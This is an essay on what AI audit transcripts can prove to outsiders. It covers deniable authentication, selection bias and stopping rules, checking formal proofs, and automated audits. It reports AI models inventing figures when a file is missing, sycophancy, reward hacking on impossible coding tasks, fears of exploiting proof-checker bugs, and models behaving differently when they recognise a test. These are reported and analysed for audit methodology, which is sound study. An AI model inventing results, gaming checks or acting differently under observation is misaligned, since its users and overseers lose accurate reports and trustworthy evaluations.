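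*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes proofs that convince only their intended recipient. In one example, a voting centre wants to convince a voter, Bob, that it counted his vote, without enabling a thug called Cindy to make him prove how he voted. The centre proves the statement "either the claim is true, or I am Bob", where being Bob means knowing Bob's secret key. Bob knows that the centre does not have his key, so he concludes that the claim is true. Cindy learns nothing from the proof, because Bob could have produced one himself whether or not the claim was true.

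The method needs a commitment, a value that fixes a number without revealing it, with a back door for Bob. In one version the prover commits to a number w by choosing a random r and computing

c = g^w × y^r mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder on division by p, and y = g^x mod p is Bob's public key for his secret x. Take p = 23, g = 2 and x = 3, so that y = 8. Committing to w = 4 with r = 5 gives c = 3. Bob, who knows x, can work out that w = 7 with r = 4 also gives 3, so he can claim afterwards that the commitment was to 7. With numbers of realistic size the prover has no practical way to do this. A commitment therefore binds the prover in Bob's eyes, while Cindy has to allow that Bob rigged it.

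Deniability fails if Cindy has reason to believe that Bob does not know his own key. Jakobsson and colleagues describe how the two could arrange this. They generate the key together, and Cindy withholds her share until the proof is over. Bob cannot forge a proof without her share, so a proof meant for him also convinces her.

### What an auditor's saved session proves

In effect, an ordinary audit record likewise shows only that either the model or the auditor wrote the text. This ambiguity results from how the web works and was not designed to protect privacy.

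An auditor usually reaches a model through a web page or an API, an interface that lets programs exchange requests and replies with the provider's computers. TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, protects the connection and assures the auditor that the replies come from the provider's server. But TLSNotary (2025), a project that builds tools for proving what a website sent, explains that TLS attaches no signature to the data that others could verify. According to Hacklines' *Authenticating shared web caches*, the server signs only the opening handshake, in which the two computers agree on keys, and both ends hold the keys that protect everything afterwards. A user can therefore change the data and recompute the check value to match, as TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains.

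So even an auditor who saves every byte of a session, together with its keys, can show at most that the provider's server opened a connection with somebody. The auditor could have written the saved replies. If they show the model inventing sales figures for a missing spreadsheet, the provider can deny that its model wrote them, and nothing in the file refutes that. The file is no better as proof when the replies show the model frankly admitting twenty times that the spreadsheet is missing.

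Most published evidence is weaker still, because forging a text file or a screenshot does not require a session key. In a thread titled *Feature request* on OpenAI's forum, a customer looks for a way to prove to someone else that the company's API returned a particular text. The customer could have edited the returned data, faked the screenshot or computed a fingerprint of some other text. The response's ID is genuine, but only the customer's own project can look it up.

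The providers could change this by signing their models' answers. In March, the blogger meawoppl (2026) wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all start immediately and that none had. In August, Flores (2026) still described answers as arriving as unattributed text in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, a proposed internet standard. No major provider appears to have adopted public signatures since.

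Anthropic's API comes closest. In a sample response in Anthropic's documentation, the block that contains the model's reasoning has a long string labelled "signature", but the block that contains the answer has none. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a page for customers who use the same models through Amazon, says the string is used to verify reasoning blocks when a customer sends them back to the API. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* notes that Anthropic keeps the key. The check goes further on recent models, where many customers can no longer edit the messages around a reasoning block in the middle of a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic can therefore detect some alterations to a conversation, but a reader with only the transcript and no access to Anthropic's servers cannot.

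Even with deniable authentication, a provider can confirm a transcript by searching its own records and announcing that the exchange took place. But the provider chooses whether to do this, and it may confirm the transcripts it likes and say nothing about the rest.

### Watching live and reading later

So far, the outsider has read a record after the conversation ended. Cryptographers call protection against such a reader off-line deniability. In 2009, Dodis, Katz and colleagues asked in *Composability and On-Line Deniability of Authentication* what happens if Bob is in touch with an outsider *during* the conversation. In their example, Bob relays each of Alice's messages to a law-enforcement agent, who tells him how to reply.

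Their definition involves three parties besides the sender and the receiver. A judge tries to determine whether the sender really authenticated a message to the receiver. An informant watches a real exchange and reports on it to the judge as it happens. A misinformant talks to the judge in the same way, but no exchange is taking place. Either may take over the sender or the receiver and use that party's secrets, but the judge learns of it. A protocol has on-line deniability if, for every efficient informant, there is an efficient misinformant whom no efficient judge can tell apart from the informant. The judge cannot speak to the sender or the receiver directly but can look up their public keys. Nobody can rewind the judge, so the misinformant cannot fake an exchange by discarding failed attempts.

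The shared-key tag passes this test, because a misinformant can make up a key and compute tags with it while the judge watches. But Dodis and colleagues prove that no protocol based on public keys can be both secure and deniable on-line if an attacker may seize either party's secrets at any moment, even if the parties can erase data.

The toy key agreement shows what an outsider can gain by taking part live. Suppose the outsider, not the auditor, secretly picks 15 and gives the auditor only the 19 to send on. The provider replies with its signed 8. The outsider and the provider can now compute the shared secret, 2, but the auditor cannot, having seen only the 8 and the 19. When a tagged answer arrives, the outsider knows that the auditor could not have made the tag. Someone who reads the same messages a week later, along with all the secret numbers, learns nothing about their origin, because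 the auditor and the outsider could have fabricated all of them.

An article in the hacker magazine Phrack describes an attack on Off-the-Record messaging in which one chat partner cooperates with an observer during the conversation and can then prove to that observer that the messages are authentic. TLSNotary openly uses the same principle by making the third party a participant in the TLS connection.

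An outsider who supplies only the questions gets weaker evidence. For example, a regulator could invent missing-file tasks on the spot and send them to the auditor one by one, expecting each answer within a minute. If the regulator keeps the tasks secret until then, it knows that the auditor and the provider cannot have rehearsed them, which later readers cannot know. But the auditor still holds the session keys and could send the questions to a different model. The auditor could also run each task five times at once and forward the best reply. A model that bluffs half the time would then appear to admit the problem in 97% of tasks (1 − 0.5^5), compared with 95% for the reliable model. To rule out these tricks, the regulator has to join the connection or question the model directly.

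### Why courts accept deniable messages

Billions of people use messaging apps with some form of cryptographic deniability, including WhatsApp and Signal, and judges still admit chats from these apps as evidence. Leiken and Park (2025), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, discuss two studies of court decisions, one American and one Swiss, which found that courts routinely do this. The researchers concluded that deniability is ineffective in practice. Leiken and Park argue that the courts are right to admit the chats, and would be right even if every judge fully understood the cryptography.

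They argue that nearly all evidence can be forged. Witnesses can lie, and people can fake letters or plant objects at a crime scene. But this makes genuine evidence impossible to identify only in a mathematical model that excludes all other information. An American court admits a chat if there is enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is what the party presenting it claims. The phone's owner usually testifies to this, at the risk of a perjury charge, and the other side can cross-examine the owner and produce its own copy of the conversation.

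This procedure does not guarantee the truth. In the late 1940s Alger Hiss maintained that the main letters in the case against him were forgeries made on different typewriters. The court admitted the letters and his conviction stood on appeal, but according to Leiken and Park it is still unclear whether they were forged.

One proposal is to replace deniability with the question of how credible a denial or a forgery would be in its setting. That depends on how easily an ordinary person could make a forgery, how long the system keeps records by default, and how good a forgery has to be to fool the people who examine it. Friends may accept a screenshot of a chatbot's silly answer without checking it, but a regulator should examine a transcript much more closely before basing a decision on it.

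The objection is right that an audit transcript should not be dismissed merely because the auditor could have typed it. In the earlier calculation, cryptographic deniability only removes one way of making the probability of forgery very small. It does not determine that probability, which an outsider still has to estimate from the auditor's record, the motives of those involved and the provider's response.

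The provider's response is informative only when the transcript damages the provider. Suppose an auditor publishes an exchange in which the model bluffs about the missing file, and an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the auditor made it up. Assume the provider would publicly dispute a fabricated exchange 90% of the time and a genuine one 20% of the time. If the provider stays silent, the probability of fabrication falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.4%. If the provider disputes the transcript, the probability rises to 33%. An outright confirmation would be even stronger evidence that the transcript is genuine, because the provider would be speaking against its own interest. Leiken and Park give the same reason for believing a creditor who agrees that she released somebody from a debt.

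Courts can tolerate forgeable evidence partly because an opponent with a second copy has good reason to object to a fake. A flattering transcript gets no such test. If an auditor publishes twenty invented admissions, the only other party with a record of what the model wrote is the provider, which benefits from them. The provider is about as likely to stay silent whether the transcript is real or fake, so the outsider's estimate stays at 10%. Even a sincere confirmation from the provider would establish only where the words came from, not what the auditor left out.

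## Findings that readers can check for themselves

Readers can check some findings without trusting whoever reported them. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and confirm that the product is 8,051, whether the numbers came from a model, an auditor or a forger. But auditors usually want to report something less easily checked than arithmetic, and how well such a finding transfers to third parties depends on what it claims about the model.

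| What the finding claims | Example | What one transcript establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model produced something checkable | The factors of a number | The factors are right, even if the transcript is a fake | Who found them, with how much help and after how many attempts |
| The model can do something | It can restore a missing file from a backup | If genuine, that it did so once | How often it succeeds, and on which other tasks |
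| The model does something at a certain rate | It reports 95% of missing files | If genuine, that the rate is above zero | Nearly everything else about the rate |
| The model never does something | It never invents figures for a missing file | One genuine invention refutes the claim, while one honest reply barely supports it | Every task that nobody tried |
| The model has a certain motive | It hides missing files to please the user | If genuine, what the model wrote | Why it wrote that |

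### A proof that nobody has to trust

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. As Williams explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than as an ordinary paper. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it, but outsiders had excellent grounds for accepting the proof the next day.

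The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that people checked.

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported this, and all of them got the same proof file.
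3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on the University of Waterloo's computers and provides the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. One independent checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results without finding an error. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the same program accepted the whole proof file in less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the checkers are ordinary programs that other people can run without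 Claude.

The number of checkers matters because any one of them may have a bug. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows how a bug made Lean present a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs this year, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof. He has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Breitner wrote one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false one. Williams notes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug.

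Software alone cannot determine whether the formal statement matches the advertised claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and cannot be proved. A statement weaker than the advertised one is more likely to mislead, because its proof can be valid. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of those papers claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

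Readers can therefore rely on a checked proof only as far as they, or experts they trust, can read its statement. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, but the statement of a recent formal proof about finite simple groups depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Checking can also require a powerful machine. When the blogger tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only on a 96-core machine that Anthropic let him use.

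### Truth and provenance

Readers cannot tell from these checks how much of the work Claude did, because an output's truth is separate from its provenance, meaning who or what produced it and with what help. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge and do not mention AI. They did not need to, since a checker returns the same result for a file regardless of who wrote it.

The file's length is one clue to who wrote it. Williams reckons that 17 million lines is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, so a machine almost certainly wrote most of it. But the length doesn't show who came up with the ideas, and for that readers depend on testimony. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's own account. Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right comparable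 situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that Claude needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and could not have done it alone.

The proof would look much the same whether most of the ideas were Claude's or Alpöge's, so it is very weak evidence for either. Alpöge's account is better evidence because he was there, although he works for the company that sells Claude.

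A similar question arose in September over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his interactions with OpenAI and his progress with Alpöge. Their work built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. Both projects used Lean, which can confirm that both sets of proofs are correct but can't show who had which idea first.

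A mathematician who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but an auditor usually needs to know the source of an output because the finding is about the model. Suppose the model in the missing-file audit replies that the spreadsheet is not in the folder. An outsider with a copy of the folder can confirm that the spreadsheet is missing, but the auditor already knew that, having removed it. The finding is that this model reported the problem, which the outsider can't confirm by looking in the folder.

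### Showing an ability without revealing the method

One success is enough to show that an ability exists, and a public challenge can let readers check that success. For example, someone unconnected with the provider could multiply two large prime numbers and publish only the product. If the provider then publishes the factors, anyone can multiply them to check that they are right. The challenger has to be independent because a provider that chose its own number could have started from the factors. Readers still can't tell how the provider got the factors, including whether the model or the staff found them, what resources that took, or whether the provider stole them from the challenger.

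Outsiders cannot check the most important recent claim about AI and cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Readers therefore have to take both the truth and the provenance of these findings on trust, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis they could check the truth of the result.

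Readers have a source besides the companies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that two days before the companies' statement, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies had disclosed only that it came from AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI then identified the findings in the American announcement as theirs. For readers who trust his agency, Whitehouse's statement is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but it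 adds little about how anyone found them.

The companies could perhaps have offered more. In March, Google's researchers faced a similar problem with an improved method for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much web traffic. They could not solve a full-size challenge, because the method needs a larger quantum computer than anyone has built. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a zero-knowledge proof that the researchers had two suitable quantum circuits, which are programs for such a computer, without revealing the circuits. One of the circuits needs 1,200 error-corrected quantum bits and 90 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of operation.

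This proof, unlike the film of the cave, can convince people who were not there. Babbush and colleagues used the Fiat–Shamir method, in which a public formula computes the test questions from the prover's material. No verifier chooses the questions by tossing coins in private, so readers do not have to wonder whether the verifier and the prover agreed on them beforehand.

Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, reports that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan soon found a flaw that let people use Google's system to prove false claims as well as true ones. One false claim was that an attack could work with no Toffoli gates, and so without any logical operations. Google's researchers corrected the flaw in April, but their algorithm had stayed secret for only a few days.

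A finder may have good reason to decline to solve a challenge, because attackers would learn from the solution which algorithm is weak and that a search for the weakness will succeed. Babbush and colleagues accepted some of that risk because they thought credible figures would prompt defenders to act sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI, who consulted the US government on what to disclose, did not name a target.

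The finder may also be unable to solve any challenge. For example, a weakness might reduce an attack from 10^38 steps to 10^32. That would alarm cryptographers, but a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would still need about three million years to complete the attack. The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat is consistent with such a weakness, but also with a practical attack that only they know about. Outsiders therefore can't conclude much from the lack of a demonstration.

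### One failure and three hundred successes

A single genuine transcript in which the model invents sales figures refutes the claim that it never does so, even if the auditor tried ten thousand tasks, used every available trick and threw away all the other results. An outsider needs to know only that the audited model wrote the reply and that the figures in it are invented.

The opposite finding, that the model never invents figures, is much harder to pass on because every discarded run matters. Even a complete and honest log cannot prove it. If the model fails in a fraction f of tasks, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tasks is

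(1 − f)^n

Auditors commonly ask how large f could be before a clean record became a surprise, with a probability of less than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tasks without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, at most one audit in twenty would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the reader believed beforehand.

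Three hundred trials without a failure are respectable evidence, but a failure rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures a day if users gave the model a million tasks with missing files daily. Like Shieber's bound, this limit holds only for the kinds of task the auditor sampled.

With a single failure in 300 tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. With 15 failures, the observed success rate is 95%, and the true rate plausibly lies between about 92% and 97%. Because these findings are about rates, an outsider needs the whole log and the sampling method to use them.

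Claims that a model *cannot* do something are also claims of absence. One good demonstration is enough to show that a model has an ability, but to show that it can't help with something dangerous, a provider has to account for every way of asking. Failed attempts are weak evidence because the auditor may have asked badly or the model may have held back. The safety claims that matter most to outsiders are therefore often the hardest to prove to them.

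In mathematics, a proof can establish that something is absent. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, a certain function never equals zero away from a particular line. Computers had checked enormous numbers of zeros without finding a counterexample, but only a proof could establish the hypothesis. Nobody has a comparable proof about how a large language model will behave on every task. But a provider could add a short conventional program that checks the folder and warns the user whenever a file is missing. Outsiders could read that program, or run a proof of its correctness through a checker. They would then only have to trust that the provider uses it.

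### Skilled answers and stated motives

If an auditor with no training in mathematics publishes a transcript that contains a correct and difficult proof, readers can be fairly sure that the auditor did not make it up. But the proof's quality doesn't show that the audited model wrote it, because another model or an expert friend could have done so. Even an honest auditor may be mistaken about which model produced the transcript. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money.

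Skill shown in a transcript is stronger evidence of who wrote it when nobody else has that skill. Before November 20, there was no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, so a transcript containing a valid one would have narrowed the possible authors to a very small group. The same transcript would not be evidence of authorship today, because anyone can paste in the published proof. Skill doesn't help at all in the missing-file audit, since anybody can type "The file is missing."

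A model's report about its own motives can be weak evidence even when outsiders can confirm where it came from. Suppose the auditor asks the model why it invented the sales figures, it replies that it did not want to disappoint the user, and the provider signs the reply so that nobody doubts its source. Outsiders then get almost all of the evidence the auditor had, but that evidence is weak because a model trained on human writing could give the same explanation whatever the real cause. If a model with the motive gives it 60% of the time and a model without the motive gives it 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Asking again may not help, because the model may repeat a stock explanation every time.

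The auditor can learn more by working out what the motive would lead the model to do. If the motive is to avoid disappointing people, the model should invent fewer figures when the user says that bad news is welcome. The auditor could run 300 tasks with that sentence and 300 without it. If the model invented figures in 15 of the first group and 90 of the second, the difference would be far too large to blame on chance, and outsiders could assess it like any other finding about rates. The difference would still not prove the motive, because the extra sentence might only have made the model check the folder more carefully. A third group of tasks, with a plain reminder to check the folder, would help separate the two explanations.

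## Selection, leading questions and other things a transcript leaves out

A published transcript can mislead even if nobody forged it, rehearsed it or attributed it to the wrong model. Its value as evidence depends on facts the auditor knows and the reader usually doesn't, such as how many tasks the auditor ran, which results it dropped, when it stopped and what it expected to find.

### One failure, or one failure in 300

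Suppose an auditor publishes a single genuine exchange in which the model invents sales figures for the missing spreadsheet. The exchange refutes the claim that the model never invents figures, but most readers will also take it as a sign that the model often does. If the auditor tried only one task, a model that invents figures in 20% of tasks would be 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 times more likely to produce this failure than one that invents them in 1%.

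If the auditor ran 300 tasks and then looked for a failure to publish, readers have learned only that at least one of the 300 failed. For the better model, the probability of that is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

The worse model is practically certain to fail at least once, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.951, or about 1.05. The published page is identical in both cases.

| Tasks behind the one published failure | Chance of a failure to publish, 1% model | Chance of a failure to publish, 20% model | Likelihood ratio |
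|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 89% | 9.3 |
| 50 | 39% | nearly 100% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 95% | nearly 100% | 1.05 |

An outsider who doesn't know how many tasks were tried has to average over the possible numbers. If one task and 300 tasks seem equally likely, the chance of seeing such a page is about 0.60 with the worse model and 0.48 with the better one, a ratio of only 1.25. The 300-task case dominates the average because a search that long nearly always produces something to publish.

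A page that looks like evidence of a bad model may come from an audit whose complete log almost rules out a bad model. Exactly one failure in 300 has a probability of about 15% if the model fails 1% of the time, and about 6 × 10^−28 if it fails 20% of the time.

Selection affects flattering results in the same way. A reliable model that admits the problem 95% of the time is 31 times as likely to produce twenty admissions in a row as a model that admits it 80% of the time. But if the auditor ran fifty batches of twenty and published the best, the 80% model had a 44% chance of producing at least one perfect batch, and the reliable model was only 2.3 times as likely to do so. Readers face the same problem if fifty teams run one batch each and only those with perfect scores write them up, even though no team chose among several batches.

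Auditors also drop runs for reasons that seem sensible at the time, such as a program crashing or a folder not loading properly. Suppose the published record has twenty admissions, and the auditor excluded four silences as technical errors. If they were technical errors that would have occurred whatever the model was like, the exclusion was correct and the ratio against the model that bluffs half the time is still 376,000. If they were ordinary silences, each one divides the ratio by ten, which leaves about 38. Outsiders can't tell which it is unless they can see the excluded runs.

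### When to stop, and where to look

A score also depends on when the auditor stopped. Suppose a model admits the problem exactly half the time. If the auditor keeps running tasks until admissions outnumber silences, which statisticians call optional stopping, that point is certain to come eventually, and half the time it comes on the first task. The auditor can then truthfully report that the model admitted the problem in most tasks.

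The likelihood ratio is less vulnerable, provided that outsiders have the whole record. A particular sequence of a admissions and b silences has probability p^a × (1 − p)^b whether or not the auditor had planned to stop there, so the stopping rule cancels out of the ratio. If the model is unreliable, the chance that the ratio in favour of reliability ever reaches k is also at most 1/k. An auditor hoping for a misleading ratio of 20 will therefore fail at least 95% of the time, even with unlimited tasks.

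Neither guarantee holds if the auditor publishes only the end of the record. If a model admits the problem 80% of the time, an auditor who waits for twenty admissions in a row needs about 430 tasks on average, which takes about 36 minutes at five seconds a task.

Auditors also choose what to look for in the results. Suppose a model stays silent in 5% of tasks of every kind. The auditor runs 1,000 tasks and sorts them into fifty groups of twenty by features such as file type, job length and the user's tone. A group should contain one silence on average, but there is a 55% chance that at least one of the fifty contains four or more. The auditor might then report that the model hides missing spreadsheets from impatient users 20% of the time. If the auditor had picked that group in advance, four silences in twenty would favour a rate of 20% over one of 5% by about 16 to 1. But an auditor who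 looks through all fifty groups afterwards would find a result at least that extreme by chance more than half the time. So it matters what the auditor expected, and a prediction is stronger evidence if the auditor can prove that it came before the results.

Scrolling through the log, noticing where the silences seem to cluster and testing only that group has much the same effect as formally testing all fifty groups. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that analysts normally form new hypotheses after seeing earlier results. A common precaution is to set aside part of the data, called a holdout set, and use it to check the conclusions. But analysts who repeatedly revise their conclusions and recheck them on the same holdout set can end up fitting them to chance patterns in that set.

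Dwork and colleagues develop ways to reuse a holdout set safely. One uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that no single item of data can affect them much. Another limits how much information the analyst receives. For example, after ten yes-or-no answers about a fixed set of tasks, an auditor can reach at most 2^10 = 1,024 different conclusions. If each false conclusion, fixed in advance, had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the final check, the chance that the auditor reaches a false conclusion that passes is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. After thirty answers there are over a billion possible conclusions, too many for this bound to guarantee anything.

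An auditor who still has access to the model rarely needs such methods, because new tasks are easy to run. After noticing a suspicious group, the auditor can write down exactly which tasks belong to it and run 300 new ones. If the 20% was due to chance, the rate will fall back to about 5%.

An auditor who only wants to show that a failure exists can search for it in any way, but can't use that search to estimate how often the failure occurs. Suppose the auditor finds that the model tends not to report missing files in jobs of more than 600 steps. To estimate how much this matters to users, the auditor needs a random sample of long jobs with a missing file, and a separate estimate of how common those jobs are. If the model fails to report the missing file in 60% of them, and they make up 2% of all jobs with a missing file, they add 1.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate for jobs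 with a missing file.

### Leading questions and the LaMDA interview

In all these examples the auditor knows more than the outsider. But the auditor may have been convinced by bad evidence, in which case the outsider is right to doubt the result. Leading questions can produce such evidence. Suppose the auditor asks, "You did notice that the file was missing, didn't you?" and the model says yes. If a model that noticed says yes 95% of the time, and one that didn't notice says yes 90% of the time, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Ten independent yeses would multiply the odds that the model noticed by only 1.7. An auditor who believes that a model that didn't notice would rarely say yes will be far too confident in the result.

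The best-known case involves LaMDA, a conversational language model at Google. In March 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine and a collaborator interviewed the model, and Lemoine presented the interview in a memo for colleagues, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). He wrote that nobody could yet say definitively whether it was. But Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reports that the conversations had convinced him, and that Google put him on leave after he spoke out.

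Lemoine asks LaMDA leading questions almost from the start of the interview. He tells it he assumes that "you would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient", and asks whether that is true. LaMDA agrees and adds that it is a person. Later he tells it that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers of this, and asks which other topics would help. LaMDA suggests its introspection, then describes meditating daily.

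A language model trained to continue a conversation plausibly would probably give such answers whether or not it was sentient. LaMDA also made plainly untrue claims. It said that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, and Lemoine remarks in the interview that it had often told him about things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. When he asked why, it said it was trying to empathise. These false claims should have lowered his confidence in its reports about its feelings, which are much harder to check.

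A simple control would have been to start new conversations by assuming the opposite, that LaMDA wanted people to know it was *not* sentient, and see whether it agreed with that too. The interview includes no such conversation. According to Lemoine's own memo, LaMDA generated personas whose properties could vary between conversations, which is a reason to expect that its answers would have differed from those in the interview.

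The memo discloses how Lemoine and his collaborator edited the interview. They combined nine conversations, four from March 28 and five from March 30, mainly to make it short enough to read in one sitting. They sometimes changed the order of the exchanges. They also reworded some of their own prompts, which they marked as edited, and joined some of LaMDA's replies to "continue" into one long answer. They say they otherwise left LaMDA's words unchanged. The chat page did not show which model was behind the persona they spoke to. In his opening note to the public version, Lemoine mentions the merged sessions and the edited prompts, but not the changed order or the joined replies.

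Because of these edits, a reader of the interview can't see what LaMDA had just been told when it gave a particular answer. But Lemoine attached the raw transcripts and gave colleagues permission to check the logs, which is more than many auditors do. Even a perfect check would have left his evidence weak, because the questions were leading. A colleague who read everything and was still unconvinced had the same information as Lemoine and had judged more accurately how easily a model produces such answers.

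Agreeable models are still a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become too ready to flatter and agree with users. More recently, *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working on software would support a bad change to the code when a user pressed them to. Judges scored this behaviour, known as sycophancy, from 1 to 10. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 5.7 with one auditor and 7.4 with another, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 averaged 3.4 and 2.4. A leading question may therefore be fairly harmless with one model but ruin the evidence from another.

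### Automated auditors and their background reading

That October study, by Slater and colleagues, examined whether audit results change when the auditor receives extra background material. It used Petri, a tool in which one language model acts as the auditor and invents an entire scenario for the model under test, including the user's messages and the results of any program that model tries to run. Other models then judge the transcript.

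GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5. They looked for sycophancy, harmful compliance (following harmful instructions hidden among harmless tasks) and reward hacking (here, using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task). In each audit, the auditor got either no extra material, a real codebase to draw on, or transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark. Each combination of behaviour, auditor, tested model and material had 20 audits, except for one with 18. Each audit could run for up to 60 turns. Three other models scored the results, and Slater and colleagues averaged their scores.

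The average scores for reward hacking were as follows.

| Auditor and model under test | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across all four pairs, the codebase cut the odds of a higher score to about a quarter, and the transcripts multiplied them by nearly 25. From the scores in the last row alone, an outsider could conclude that Grok 4.5 almost never cheats or nearly always does, depending on what its auditor had read.

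The auditors who received the transcripts also received the benchmark's abstract, a short summary of what it tests. In a follow-up experiment, the abstract alone produced most of the increase, probably because it gave the auditors a better idea of what to try. The transcripts therefore probably did not help by revealing the tested model's habits. When Slater and colleagues switched to another team's description of reward hacking, the increase from transcripts disappeared, while a set of codebases still clearly lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

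The extra material had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours. For harmful compliance, the comparison covers only the Grok auditor, because OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's requests unless it had the codebase. Slater and colleagues rightly disclose this and exclude those audits from the analysis. With 20 audits per combination, the individual averages are rough, and no people checked the judges' scores. But the differences in the last row are much too large to be explained by sampling error.

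Each auditor was trying to provoke cheating, so the three scores in that row measure how well particular searches succeeded, not the "true" rate of cheating. The study therefore shows that outsiders can't compare two such scores without the instructions and background material behind them, which a transcript of what the tested model saw may not include. It does not show that automated audits are useless for finding failures.

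### Models that recognise a test

Slater and colleagues suggest two reasons why the codebase lowered the scores. It may have limited the auditor's imagination, or it may have made the scenario more realistic, so that the tested model behaved as it would in real work. More generally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test.

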